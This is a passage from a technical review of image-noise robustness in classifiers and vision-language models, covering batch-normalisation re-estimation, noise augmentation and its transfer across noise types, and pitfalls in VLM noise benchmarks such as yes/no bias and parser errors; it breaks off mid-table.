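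Kim and colleagues also tried to rule out the pretrained weights as the cause by replacing parts of a CLIP model with parts of a supervised one. This control is weak because the replacement parts often damaged the network. Replacing the second block, for example, lowered clean accuracy from 90.7% to 40.7%. The row for *s* = 0.5 in that comparison also repeats the figures that another table gives for CLIP's own constants. A better control compared networks trained with and without an extra normalisation layer that only the CLIP transformers have. The layer improved accuracy under noise, so it can't be the cause.

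### Why the patterns may not hold for other noises

All these experiments used Gaussian noise. Kim and colleagues added "Against Gaussian Noise" to the study's title when they presented it at the ICML conference in 2026. They extend some of the formulas to other kinds of noise but report no experiments on those kinds.

The formulas change little for shot noise, because averaging also reduces independent noise whose variance depends on brightness. Impulse noise, however, replaces a share *p* of the pixels, which moves the average of a uniform patch with brightness *x* by *p*(½ − *x*). A wider filter doesn't remove this shift. Max pooling is even more sensitive, because a single white dot on a dark background determines the output. At *p* = 0.09, a window of nine black pixels has a 34% chance of containing at least one white dot. A few such dots would not change the median, the middle value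 of the window. A stem or pooling layer that helps against Gaussian noise may therefore not help equally against impulse noise.

### How noise upsets batch normalisation

Many convolutional networks contain batch normalisation layers, which keep the values inside the network in a steady range. Each filter produces one channel of values, and the layer treats every channel separately. If *z* is a value in the channel, and μ and τ are the channel's mean and standard deviation, the output is

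$$y=\gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\tau}+\beta,$$

where γ and β are learned constants. During training, the layer calculates μ and τ from the current batch of images. It also keeps running averages of them, and uses these stored values once training is over.

The stored values describe clean images. Suppose a channel has a stored mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and noise adds an independent variance of 3. The standard deviation is now 2, so the next layer receives values twice as spread out as in training. Most of these networks then set negative values to zero. On a plain background where the clean value is 0, the noise (standard deviation 1.73) averages 0 before this step and 0.7 afterward. The next layer's inputs therefore have the wrong mean as well as the wrong spread, and the errors can build up from layer to layer.

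The simplest repair is to recalculate μ and τ by running noisy images through the network. This needs no labels and does not change the learned weights. In the example, τ becomes 2 and the spread returns to 1. The repair restores the range that later layers were trained on, but it does not improve the signal-to-noise ratio, so it cannot recover the information that the noise destroyed.

Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, applied this repair to 25 ImageNet models, and all of them improved on ImageNet-C. ResNet-50's mCE fell from 76.7 to 62.2. Its error rates under the three noises show how closely the stored averages have to match the images:

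| Images | Averages from clean images | Averages from noisy images |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 23.9% | 93.6% |
| Noisy | 73.3% | 58.4% |

The network failed on almost all clean photographs when it used averages taken from noisy images, although its weights had not changed. A mismatch in these averages alone can therefore make a network fail almost completely. In the Tamil handwriting test, MnasNet and the three other networks that lost much accuracy under Gaussian noise all use batch normalisation, but so do VGG16-BN and GoogLeNet, which lost little.

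### Re-estimation as a diagnosis

If new averages restore most of a model's accuracy, the network was still extracting useful features from the noisy images, but at the wrong scale. If they restore little, the noise has probably damaged the features themselves. In figures from Schneider and colleagues, noise raised ResNet-50's error by 49 points, and new averages removed 15 of them, or about 30%. They conclude that shifts in mean and spread explain most of the damage from common corruptions, but these figures suggest a smaller share.

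The size of the shift is also informative. With the subscripts "old" for the stored values and "new" for those from noisy images, the squared distance for one channel is

$$d^2=\left(\frac{\mu_{\text{new}}-\mu_{\text{old}}}{\tau_{\text{old}}}\right)^2+\left(\frac{\tau_{\text{new}}}{\tau_{\text{old}}}-1\right)^2.$$

Schneider and colleagues averaged this kind of distance over the layers and fitted a straight line relating it to error under speckle noise. The line predicted the error under Gaussian, shot and impulse noise to within 5.8 points on average. A tester can therefore use unlabelled images to get a rough warning and to see which layers shift most.

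The repair takes few images. With new averages alone, about eight images were enough to match the unrepaired ResNet-50, and 32 gave most of the benefit. For smaller samples, Schneider and colleagues blend the old and new averages, counting the old ones as if they came from *N* images. With *N* = 16, a single noisy image lowered mCE from 76.7 to 71.4. The repair by Benz and colleagues also raised accuracy from 58.1% to 63.3% in a network already trained for robustness.

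Newer work confirms that using new averages helps most under noise. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, tested one network under all 75 conditions of CIFAR-10-C. Using new averages raised accuracy by 25.9 points under noise but only 4.6 under weather effects. Under the strongest impulse noise, accuracy rose from 27.1% to 63.7%. TENT, which also adjusts γ and β to make the network's answers more confident, reached 67.0%.

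Accuracy measured with new averages should appear alongside the ordinary accuracy. The new figure is relevant to a scanner that produces the same noise all day, but much less relevant to a service that receives single pictures from many cameras.

### When re-estimation fails

New averages can lower accuracy when the network already performs well. Guha Majumdar and Saha found this in 7 of the 75 conditions, all mild changes in brightness, fog, contrast or focus, where the network was at least 90% accurate without the new averages. The losses were small, such as 0.8 points for the mildest brightness change.

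The method also assumes that all the images in a batch share the same corruption. When Schneider and colleagues mixed the corruptions and severities of ImageNet-C together, ResNet-50's error fell only from 61.1% to 60.9%, because an average over many corruptions fits none of them well. *Adapt in the Wild* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identifies two further problems, small batches and batches with an uneven mix of classes. If a batch contains only dogs, the new averages include the features that dogs share, and normalization subtracts them. Testers should therefore shuffle the images first so that each batch contains a mix of classes. Methods like TENT can also drive a network to give every image the same label. *MixTTA* (2026) proposes a correction for single images and mixed corruptions, and reports gains in both settings.

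Very large training sets can make the repair useless or harmful. Schneider and colleagues tested a large network pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, and new averages raised its mCE from 45.7 to 47.3. *A Lost Opportunity for Vision-Language Models* (2024) found far greater damage in CLIP's convolutional models. New averages raised the ResNet-50's error, averaged over several datasets, from 50.2% to 74.1%. The paper suggests that CLIP's broad training data and very large training batches may have caused this.

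Most vision transformers and ConvNeXt use layer normalisation, which calculates the mean and spread from each input. They have no stored averages to replace, so this check can't explain their failures. *Test Time Adaptation Using Adaptive Quantile Recalibration* (Mehrbod, Vianna and colleagues, 2025) offers a substitute that works with any type of normalisation. The method records 101 percentiles of each channel on training images, then adjusts the values from the test images to match those percentiles.

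Under Gaussian noise at severity 3, replacing the stored averages in a ResNet-50 with batch normalisation raised its accuracy from 27.6% to 45.5%, and percentile matching raised it to 48.3%. Percentile matching also raised the accuracy of one vision transformer, which stores no averages, from 39.3% to 43.8%. But it lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-50 with group normalisation, which also stores no averages, from 54.5% to 50.9%. A drop after percentile matching therefore doesn't prove that the noise has destroyed the features.

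## Training on one noise and testing on another

Replacing a network's stored averages leaves its weights unchanged. The more common remedy is augmentation, which trains the network on images with added noise. This usually works well for the noise used in training. It is less clear whether it also helps with other noises, because two experiments, from 2018 and 2020, reached nearly opposite conclusions.

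### Specialists that failed on a different noise

In the second part of their 2018 study, Geirhos and colleagues trained nine versions of ResNet-50 from scratch to sort photographs into 16 everyday categories. Each network trained on one kind of image, such as ordinary colour photographs, blurred photographs or photographs with uniform noise. The strength of the distortion varied randomly between images, over the same levels as in the test.

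The specialist networks beat people by a wide margin on the distortions they had trained on. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, the greyscale form of impulse noise, scored close to chance on uniform noise, and a network trained on uniform noise did no better on salt-and-pepper noise. The researchers thought people would find the two types of noise about equally hard, though they checked this only informally.

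Training on more kinds of image hardly helped. Two further networks trained for twice as long on every kind of image except one of the two noises. They did well on the eight kinds they had trained on, but scored only 11% to 14% on the missing noise. A network trained only on that noise scored over 70%, and guessing would score 6.25%.

The researchers converted the photographs to greyscale and reduced their contrast to 30% before adding either noise. Both specialists had trained on such images, so unfamiliar contrast can't explain their failures. But low contrast makes the noise much stronger relative to the image. Pixel values in ImageNet have a standard deviation of about 0.225, and reducing the contrast to 30% lowers it to about 0.07. Uniform noise of width 0.2, a middle setting, has a standard deviation of 0.12, or 1.7 times that of the image. The mildest salt-and-pepper noise replaced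 10% of the pixels, and its root-mean-square change (the square root of the average squared change) was about 0.16, or 2.4 times the image's standard deviation. The strongest setting replaced 95% of the pixels.

### Noise training that carried over

Rusak, Schott and colleagues got much better transfer in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020). They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 already trained on clean ImageNet photographs, adding Gaussian noise to half of the images in each batch, and tested it on ImageNet-C. Because Gaussian noise is one of the 15 corruptions in that suite, they also trained a network on speckle noise, which is not among them.

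The "three noises" column in the table is calculated from the published results for Gaussian, shot and impulse noise.

| Training | Clean | Three noises | Other 12 corruptions | All 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 27% | 42.3% | 39.2% |
| Speckle noise | 75.8% | 54% | 44.5% | 46.4% |
| Gaussian noise, five strengths | 76.1% | 65% | 45.2% | 49.2% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 75.9% | 58% | 47.1% | 49.4% |
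| Learned noise (ANT) | 76.0% | 65% | 47.7% | 51.1% |
| AugMix | 77.5% | 40% | 50.4% | 48.3% |

The speckle result is the clearest evidence that training on one type of noise can make a model more robust to others. Training on speckle noise raised accuracy from 29% to 55% under Gaussian noise, from 27% to 58% under shot noise and from 24% to 49% under impulse noise.

Training on noise helped much less on the other twelve corruptions. Training with σ = 0.5 raised average accuracy over all 15 by 10 points, about 6 of which came from the three noises. Among the other twelve, the largest gains were on corruptions that damage fine detail, such as glass blur (from 27% to 38%) and pixelation (from 45% to 55%). Accuracy under brightness and contrast changes stayed the same, and accuracy in fog fell by 2 points. AugMix, which adds no noise, scored lower than the noise-trained network over all 15 corruptions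 but 3 points higher on the twelve. AugMix is therefore the better choice for images that are blurred but not noisy.

The pattern was different on the handwritten digits of MNIST-C. Training with Gaussian noise raised average accuracy from 86.9% to 92.4%, and about half of the gain came from fog, where accuracy rose from 50% to 91%. The corruptions on which accuracy improves therefore depend on the images as well as the training noise.

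Accuracy on the twelve other corruptions also depended on the strength of the training noise. It was highest at about σ = 0.5, which is stronger than any Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. Rusak and colleagues explain that weaker noise leaves the images too similar to clean ones, while stronger noise makes the network overfit to that noise. Compared with training at σ = 0.5, training on the five strengths used in the test raised accuracy on the three noises by 7 points but lowered it on the other corruptions by 2 points.

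### A second network that learns harmful noise

Rusak and colleagues also trained a small network, the generator, to produce the most harmful noise it could. The generator starts from Gaussian noise and transforms each pixel's noise separately, so its output has no spatial pattern. The classifier *f*, with weights θ, and the generator, with weights φ, train against each other:

$$\min_{\theta}\,\max_{\phi}\;E_{(x,y)\sim D}\,E_{\delta\sim p_\phi}\big[\,L\big(f_\theta(\mathrm{clip}(x+\delta)),\,y\big)\big].$$

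Here δ is the noise, *p*<sub>φ</sub> is the distribution the generator draws it from, and *L* is the classifier's loss. Updates to the generator raise the loss, and updates to the classifier lower it. The total size of the noise is fixed, because otherwise the generator could raise the loss just by making the noise stronger.

Half of each batch is clean, 30% has the generator's current noise, and 20% has noise from earlier versions of the generator. Including the earlier noise keeps the classifier from forgetting how to handle it. Leaving it out lowered accuracy on ImageNet-C from 51.1% to 48.9%.

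To measure the effect, the researchers increased the noise on each test image until the classifier misclassified it. The next table gives the median root-mean-square change per pixel value at that point, calculated from the published totals for whole images. Higher numbers mean a more robust network.

| Training | Gaussian noise | Uniform noise | Learned noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
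| Gaussian, σ = 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Gaussian, five strengths | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Learned noise | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

Training on Gaussian noise protected the network just as well against uniform noise as against Gaussian noise. This is probably because each filter adds up many pixels, and the sum of many independent random numbers roughly follows a bell curve whether the numbers are Gaussian or uniform.

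Training on five noise strengths more than tripled the network's tolerance of Gaussian noise, but raised its tolerance of learned noise only from 0.04 to 0.06. Like Gaussian noise, learned noise is independent from pixel to pixel, but it can include rare large jumps or shift all three colour channels together. A network can therefore handle both Gaussian and uniform noise and still be fragile under another kind of pixel-level noise.

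A variant of the generator that links neighbouring pixels within a 3 × 3 square produces small blotches instead of single dots. Training with it gave 39% accuracy on images with snow, compared with 36% for the version without links.

### Why the two studies disagree

The experiments differed in at least five ways.

| | 2018 study | 2020 study |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | random | trained on clean ImageNet |
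| Images | grey, 30% contrast | colour, full contrast |
| Share of training images without noise | about one in eight for each noise specialist | half |
| Training noise | uniform or salt-and-pepper, up to very strong | Gaussian or speckle, moderate |
| Unseen noise in the test | salt-and-pepper or uniform | mainly shot and impulse, at milder settings |

Noise strength, which Rusak and colleagues mainly blame, explains the failure of the salt-and-pepper specialist better than that of the uniform-noise specialist. They are only partly right that the levels in the 2018 study were "vastly higher" than their own. After clipping, their best training noise (σ = 0.5) has a root-mean-square change of about 0.35. Relative to the contrast of the images, that is as strong as uniform noise of width 0.18 in the 2018 study. Three of that study's seven noisy settings for uniform noise were milder than this,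 but all of its salt-and-pepper settings were harsher. Rusak and colleagues tested the effect of strength on both ImageNet-C and MNIST-C, but only for Gaussian noise.

They also report, without giving figures, that training from random weights worked less well than fine-tuning. Training from random weights can still produce transfer, though. Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026), in *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, trained a convolutional network from scratch on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. After every five clean epochs (full passes through the training set), they added Gaussian noise to all images for one epoch. Average error on the corruptions other than noise fell from 47.1% to 43.2%.

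A lack of clean images also doesn't fully explain the result. The two networks trained on eight kinds of image had ordinary colour photographs in their training data, but they still reached only 11% to 14% on the noise left out of training.

A comparison using Inception v3 shows that training methods can make a large difference. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* trained the network from scratch, adding noise of varying strength up to σ = 0.4 to every image. Rusak and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained copy, adding noise with σ = 0.4 to half of the images.

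| Inception v3 | Gaussian noise, before and after | Impulse noise, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch, noise on every image | 36.6%, 40.3% | 34.7%, 37.7% |
| Fine-tuned, noise on half of the images | 42.0%, 60.8% | 38.5%, 59.4% |

In both cases accuracy rose about as much under impulse noise as under Gaussian noise, so robustness carried over. The first method gave poor results because the network barely improved even on the noise it had trained on. The comparison can't show which change helped, because the starting weights, the mix of noise strengths and the share of clean images all changed at once.

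Low contrast may also have encouraged networks to learn a shortcut, though neither team tested this. At 30% contrast, no original pixel is close to black or white, so any black or white pixel must be noise. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise could learn to ignore those pixels and use the rest, which are intact. This would not help with uniform noise, which changes every pixel. The shortcut would also be less reliable in full-contrast photographs, where some black and white pixels belong to the picture.

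Harsh noise combined with low contrast seems the most likely cause of the disagreement. The type of noise alone can't explain it, because training on speckle or Gaussian noise helped a great deal against the impulse noise in ImageNet-C. A good test would be to repeat the 2018 training with full-contrast colour images and milder salt-and-pepper noise, then measure accuracy under uniform noise. If accuracy stayed near chance, this explanation would be wrong.

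### How much noisy data a training set needs

A network needs only a small share of noisy training images to learn to handle a particular kind of noise. In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with noise or blur on between 0% and 100% of the training images, repeating each setting ten times. When salt-and-pepper noise replaced 20% of the pixels in every test image, a network trained only on clean images was about 25% accurate. With noise on 10% to 20% of the training images, accuracy rose to about 91%, while accuracy on clean images fell by at most one percentage point. Results for Gaussian noise and blur also levelled off once about 10% of the training images were noisy or blurred.

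The researchers describe the noise as a regulariser, something that helps a network generalise. But each test used the same type and strength of noise as the training, so the network may have learned only that noise. The results suggest that someone who knows exactly which noise a scanner produces can start with a small share of noisy training images, but they don't show that 10% is enough to make a network robust to other noises.

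The right amount also depends on how much clean accuracy the developer is willing to lose. When Wiemann and colleagues limited the size of weight updates in noisy epochs, clean error fell slightly, from 25.7% to 24.9%. Without the limit, the network became more robust to corruptions, but its clean error rose to 27.6%. More frequent noisy epochs had a similar effect.

Wiemann and colleagues also conclude that training with impulse noise works better for convolutional networks and training with Gaussian noise works better for transformers. Their ImageNet results fit this. Impulse noise improved ResNet-50's score on the corruptions other than noise from 88.1 to 86.2 (lower is better), while Gaussian noise improved it to 87.2. For a vision transformer, Gaussian noise gave the larger improvement. But the convolutional network trained on CIFAR-100 did better on the full corruption suite with Gaussian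 noise, averaging 47.5% error compared with 49.3% for impulse noise. The ordinary ResNet-50 in the study was also unusually weak, with an mCE of 89.1 compared with 76.7 in the original ImageNet-C results. Developers should probably try both noises instead of choosing by architecture.

### Adding noise inside the network

Researchers can also add noise to a network's internal values instead of its input images. Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues tested this in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026), using a small convolutional network that classifies pictures of clothing. They ran clean and altered versions of each training image through the network and recorded how the alteration changed the values in one layer. They then gave that layer Gaussian noise with the same pattern of variation as those changes, and retrained the later layers on clean images.

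The table shows accuracy at severity 4 for three alterations. Unpatterned noise has the same strength in every value of the layer and is uncorrelated between values. In each row, the patterned noise came from the same alteration used in the test.

| Alteration | No added noise | Unpatterned noise | Patterned noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 59% | 62% | 82% |
| Impulse noise | 57% | 69% | 82% |
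| Motion blur | 30% | 29% | 64% |

Each pattern helped mostly against the alteration it came from. A pattern taken from motion blur, for example, gave little protection against other changes. The main exception was Gaussian and impulse noise, where a pattern from either also helped with the other. This agrees with the 2020 study and makes it less likely that the 2018 failures reflect a general barrier between types of noise.

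The method needs examples of the alteration in advance, so it is closer to training on a known noise than to a general defence. Stronger internal noise also lowered accuracy on clean images. Preble and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept, and they studied transfer between these alterations only in the small network.

### How to report results after noise training

A report on a noise-trained model should name every noise and strength used in training, and score unseen corruptions separately. Rusak and colleagues put a score in brackets if the test included a corruption used in training. They also gave averages that excluded Gaussian, shot and impulse noise, leaving out all three because they are so similar.

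Deciding which noises count as unseen takes some judgement. Rusak and colleagues did not bracket the score of the network trained with 3 × 3 blotches, arguing that this noise differs enough from the test noises. But that network scored 64% to 65% on the three noises, almost the same as the network trained on single-pixel learned noise, whose score they did bracket. It would be safer to treat both scores as results on familiar noise.

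*BIRD* (2025), a study of transferring robustness from one network to another, uses a stricter split. The original networks train on the 15 main corruptions of ImageNet-C, and the networks that inherit their robustness are tested only on the suite's four extra corruptions. However, speckle noise closely resembles the three noises used in training, and Gaussian blur resembles defocus blur. The results for the other two, spatter and saturation, are therefore better evidence of general robustness, and averaging all four would hide them.

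The overlapping score of Laugros and colleagues can help sort the corruptions. If training on one corruption gives most of the benefit of training on another, the second should not count as unseen. For a network trained on Gaussian noise, the tester would report one average for Gaussian noise, one for shot, impulse and speckle noise, and one for corruptions with little overlap. ImageNet-C-bar is a good source for the last group.

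## Testing models that answer questions about images

A vision-language model takes an image and a written question and writes an answer. Most consist of a vision encoder, which turns the image into lists of numbers, and a language model, which processes those numbers together with the question. These models complicate noise tests because they can often guess the answer from the question alone, so their accuracy may stay well above chance even when noise has made the image useless. They also answer in text, so the tester needs a parser, a program that extracts the answer, and a parsing error looks the same as an error by the model.

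### Accuracy without the image

In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) show that a model can score well above chance on questions about images without seeing the images. They connected a vision encoder to GLM-5.3, a large language model without vision, and tested it on MMMU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions about images from many academic subjects. GLM-5.3 answered 62.9% correctly with the images and 41.9% without them. Random guessing would score about 12%.

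For such a model, a collapse means a fall to the no-image baseline *a*<sub>∅</sub>, its accuracy when the tester removes the image and keeps the question. Saxena and colleagues define visual gain as clean accuracy minus this baseline:

$$G=a_0-a_\varnothing.$$

Their relative corruption error divides the accuracy drop by the visual gain:

$$\mathrm{RCE}_{c,s}=\frac{a_0-a_{c,s}}{G}.$$

At 0%, the corruption does not reduce the model's performance. At 100%, it removes the whole benefit of having an image, and above 100% the model would do better without one.

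GLM-5.3 has a visual gain of 21.04 points, and noise with σ = 1.0 lowered its accuracy by 21.42 points. Its relative corruption error is therefore

$$\frac{21.42}{21.04}\approx 102\%.$$

The model still answered about 41% of the questions correctly, but the noisy images no longer helped it. The 102% drop is approximate because Lee and colleagues measured it on 1,550 of the 1,730 questions, after using the other 180 to choose the noise strength. Milder noise caused no clear loss of accuracy.

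Relative corruption error becomes unreliable when the visual gain is small. Saxena and colleagues report two alterations with an error above 100% for Qwen3-VL-4B on MMMU-Pro, and call them adversarial. Each alteration lowered accuracy by 7.4 points, while the visual gain was 7.1. They report using 532 questions, but no whole number of correct answers out of 532 gives either published accuracy, 31.5% or 40.7%. The clean accuracies of all nine models are consistent with 324 questions. If the test used 324, the difference between 7.4 and 7.1 points is one question.

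### Noise does less damage than enlargement or distortion

VLM-RobustBench, by Saxena and colleagues, tests 11 open models with 49 alterations. Of these, 42 come in three strengths, and the other seven, such as flipping the image, are either on or off, which makes 133 conditions. Nine of the models answer directly with a letter, and the other two, both versions of Qwen3-VL, reason at length first.

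The benchmark uses MMMU-Pro and MMBench. MMBench is the better test of vision because its questions depend more on the picture. The nine models' average visual gain was 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro. The table shows how many points each model family lost on MMBench.

| Alteration | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3.5 | Molmo2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlargement, strongest | 28.7 | 30.6 | 33.5 | 32.1 |
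| Elastic distortion, strongest | 25.3 | 26.3 | 24.7 | 23.4 |
| Shot noise, strongest | 5.1 | 12.4 | 5.6 | 12.9 |
| Glass blur, mildest | 7.0 | 9.8 | 6.9 | 10.7 |
| Glass blur, strongest | 4.1 | 7.1 | 6.1 | 5.5 |

Shot noise affected the model families very differently, removing about 29% of Gemma's visual gain but only 11% of Qwen's. Enlargement and elastic distortion did severe damage to every family, with losses of up to 34 points for a single model.

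Saxena and colleagues conclude that these models tolerate noise, compression and brightness changes much better than changes to shape or resolution. The tolerance of noise is partly due to the settings tested. The strongest Gaussian noise has σ = 0.10, which is between severities 1 and 2 of ImageNet-C, while the strongest shot noise has λ = 5, which matches severity 4. On a mid-grey pixel, the expected squared change from this shot noise, before clipping, is ten times that from the Gaussian noise. Shot noise was the only type of noise among any model's five most harmful alterations on MMBench.

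Strong noise can reduce accuracy only slightly. *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) reports that noise at severity 5 lowered a LLaVA model's accuracy on one question set from 61.9% to 57.4%. With the paper's training method, accuracy fell by 3.1 points instead of 4.5.

The accuracy loss on enlarged images may not reflect a weakness in the models. Saxena and colleagues attribute it to interpolation, which fills in new pixels between the old ones and may disturb the patches that the vision encoder reads. Their list of settings gives only the enlargement factors, 1.5, 3 and 6. If the code also crops the enlarged image back to its original size, a factor of 6 leaves one thirty-sixth of the picture, and much of the loss would come from missing content. A tester can check for cropping by looking at the output images before reusing this alteration.

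Alterations can also change the correct answer, which rarely happens with classifiers. Mirroring an image swaps left and right, so a model that reads the mirrored image correctly will be marked wrong on a question about position. This may explain part of the 6.9 points that the nine models lost on average when MMBench images were flipped horizontally. Random noise doesn't change the correct answer as long as the image remains legible.

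Longer reasoning did not make the models more robust to noise. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B had a clean accuracy of 50% on MMMU-Pro, compared with 35% for the direct version, but its worst-case drop was larger, at 23 points against 9.

### Stronger settings are not always harder

Mild glass blur lowered the nine models' MMBench scores by an average of 8.1 points, while severe darkening lowered them by 1.6. Stronger glass blur lowered scores less than mild glass blur did. In ImageNet-C, this corruption swaps neighbouring pixels and smooths the result. VLM-RobustBench's stronger settings increase only the smoothing, which may hide the swapped pixels better.

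Saxena and colleagues checked every combination of model and alteration for cases in which a stronger setting caused a smaller drop. They found at least one such reversal in 30% of the combinations on MMBench and 56% on MMMU-Pro. Many of the reversals on MMMU-Pro are probably due to chance, although they argue that the reversals reflect true model behaviour because they fixed the random seeds. Fixing the seeds removes the randomness in the alterations but not in the choice of questions. If an alteration had no effect, three chance drops would fall in ascending order only one time in six, so about 83% of combinations would show a reversal, ignoring ties. The reversal for glass blur is convincing because it appears in all four families.

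Sampling error also matters for the alterations that the benchmark calls benign, which lower accuracy by at most one point. With 869 MMBench questions, an accuracy of 88% has a standard error of 1.1 points. Comparing the same questions with and without the alteration reduces this error. At the mildest settings, an average of 1.8% of answers changed from right to wrong and 1.1% from wrong to right, so the drop has a standard error of about 0.6 points. A measured loss of one point could therefore reflect a true loss of anything from zero to two points. On MMBench, 304 of the 378 combinations at the mildest setting are labeled benign, but the test is too small to show that all of them are harmless.

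### Noise that turns "Yes" into "No"

A further problem with yes-or-no questions is that noise can bias models towards one answer. *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple, tested three models on computer-drawn scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders, using questions such as "Is there a gray sphere in the image?" As Gaussian noise, glass blur or motion blur became stronger, the models increasingly switched from "Yes" to "No", and their accuracy fell towards zero.

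Guessing on yes-or-no questions should score 50%, but here the correct answer was always "Yes". Let *q* be the share of questions whose correct answer is "Yes", and suppose the model ignores the image and answers "Yes" with probability *r*. Its expected accuracy is

$$a=qr+(1-q)(1-r).$$

If half the correct answers are "Yes", *q* = ½ and the accuracy is 50% whatever the value of *r*. If every correct answer is "Yes", *q* = 1 and the accuracy is *r*. A model that always answers "No" then scores 0%, but it would score 100% if every correct answer were "No". Accuracy far below chance is therefore a sign that the model usually gives one answer when the other is usually correct.

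This also affects the ranking of the models. Llama-3.2-11B had the highest accuracy under Gaussian noise and LLaVA-7B under both kinds of blur, while Qwen3-VL-8B had the lowest under all three. But when every correct answer is "Yes", the most accurate model is the one that says "Yes" most often. In one example, Llama kept answering "Yes" even at the strongest Gaussian noise, when probably almost nothing in the scene was visible. Qwen's "No" is arguably the more sensible reply to such an image, since the model had no option to say that the object can't be seen.

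The switch was gradual on photographs. Fedzechkina and colleagues measured the probability LLaVA assigned to "Yes" for about 1,000 photographs that contained the object in question. It fell from 0.84 on clean images to 0.47 under moderate Gaussian noise and 0.03 under the strongest. The surroundings also influenced the answer. At the second-strongest level, the probability was 0.09 when noise covered the whole image but 0.35 when it covered only the object. A model may infer a traffic light from the street around it, so adding noise to the object alone is a poor test of whether the model can still detect it.

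A tester should use equal numbers of "Yes" and "No" questions and report the accuracy on each kind separately. Fedzechkina and colleagues created equal numbers of both for their main experiments, so the missing half of this comparison would be easy to add.

### A clean score of zero

*BRUCE* (Rehman and Shafique, 2026) tested seven models on science and mathematics questions with blurred, low-contrast, cropped and rotated images, but did not test random noise. Claude Opus 4.7 answered none of the unaltered questions correctly in MMJEE, a set of chemistry questions.

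All the published clean scores on this set are multiples of 1/46, so the set probably contains 46 questions. If each had four options and one correct answer, random guessing would score zero about twice in a million attempts. Some questions have several correct answers, which makes them harder to guess, but a score of zero would still be surprising.

Rehman and Shafique reject an implementation error as the explanation, partly because repeated runs gave the same result. Repeated runs rule out chance, but a faulty parser or a length limit that cuts off the answer would also cause the same failure every time. They also suggest that the model may perform poorly on certain question formats.

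Other results in the paper suggest a fault in the scoring or the test setup. When the researchers removed one side of the image, Claude's accuracy on the same chemistry set rose to an average of 13.6%. Removing part of a diagram can't supply missing chemistry knowledge, although it could change the length or form of the answer. In the main test, accuracy averaged only 0.8% over four alterations, one of which was cropping to the centre, so accuracy on the centre crops can't have been above about 3.3%. It seems unlikely that one kind of cropping would help so much more than the other unless the two experiments also differed in some other way.

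Claude also scored only 58.5% on an easier set of chemistry questions, where InternVL2.5-8B, a much smaller model, scored 85.1%. Reading the 46 raw answers and counting those without a recognizable option letter would probably show whether such answers explain Claude's low score.

LLaVA's scores also look suspicious, because on two of the three question sets its average accuracy on altered images matched its accuracy on clean images to two decimal places. The model may have ignored the images, or the altered images may never have reached it. A run without images would help distinguish these explanations.

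The paper's robustness index is also undefined when clean accuracy is zero, because one part of it divides accuracy on altered images by clean accuracy. The paper still reports an average index of 0.298 for Claude on MMJEE, slightly better than the 0.312 for GPT-4.1, which answered 21.7% of the clean questions correctly.

Unreadable answers can affect a comparison even when the parser works as intended. In a test by Lee and colleagues, GLM-5.2 gave no readable answer to 44.5% of questions that came with several images, but to only 1.7% of the same questions without the images. The scoring program replaced each unreadable answer with a random choice, so nearly half of the answers scored with images were guesses. A noise test should report the share of unreadable answers in every condition, because noise may change how a model phrases its reply as well as how it interprets the image.

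### Compressed models under blur

Developers often compress a model so it can run on a phone or a small computer, for example by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, Erol (2026) compared a 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with SmolVLM2-500M, a model with far fewer weights. On 100 images that both had handled correctly, moderate Gaussian blur lowered each model's accuracy by 3 points, with a 95% interval of 0 to 7 points for each.

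The uncompressed version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 97% with and without blur, and Erol takes this as a sign that compression makes the model more sensitive. The evidence is weak because of how the images were chosen. The 4-bit version started at 100%, so its accuracy could only fall, while the uncompressed version had three errors that blur might have corrected. A fairer comparison would use all the images, or choose them with a model that isn't part of the test.

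The same study found a much larger difference on negated questions. Erol took objects visible in the picture and asked whether it was true that they were *not* shown. SmolVLM2 wrongly answered "Yes" 98% to 100% of the time. The 4-bit Qwen model correctly answered "No" 49% of the time on one dataset and 86% on the other. The correct answer was always "No", so the test can't distinguish a failure to understand negation from a tendency to answer "Yes".

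The scoring was also loose. It counted a reply as correct if the letters "no" appeared anywhere in its first 20 characters, so "Yes, it is not shown" would pass. A caption counted as correct if it shared a single word with the reference caption. By that standard SmolVLM2 scored 92.2% and Qwen 91.0%, and Erol warns against taking these scores as evidence of equal quality. Loose scoring is a particular problem in a noise test, because a caption can get most of the picture wrong and still pass.

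### Closed models under noise

*Geometric Parrots* (Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent noise test of closed models. The researchers generated diagrams and simple scenes by computer, so the correct answers follow from the program that drew them. They then added Gaussian noise at three strengths and asked ten models, most of them closed, the same questions. The strongest noise, σ = 40 on the 0-to-255 scale, is slightly weaker than severity 3 of ImageNet-C. The table shows results for six of the models.

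| Model | Clean | σ = 15 | σ = 25 | σ = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.1% | 65.5% | 64.7% | 64.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.4% | 59.9% | 58.6% | 56.2% |
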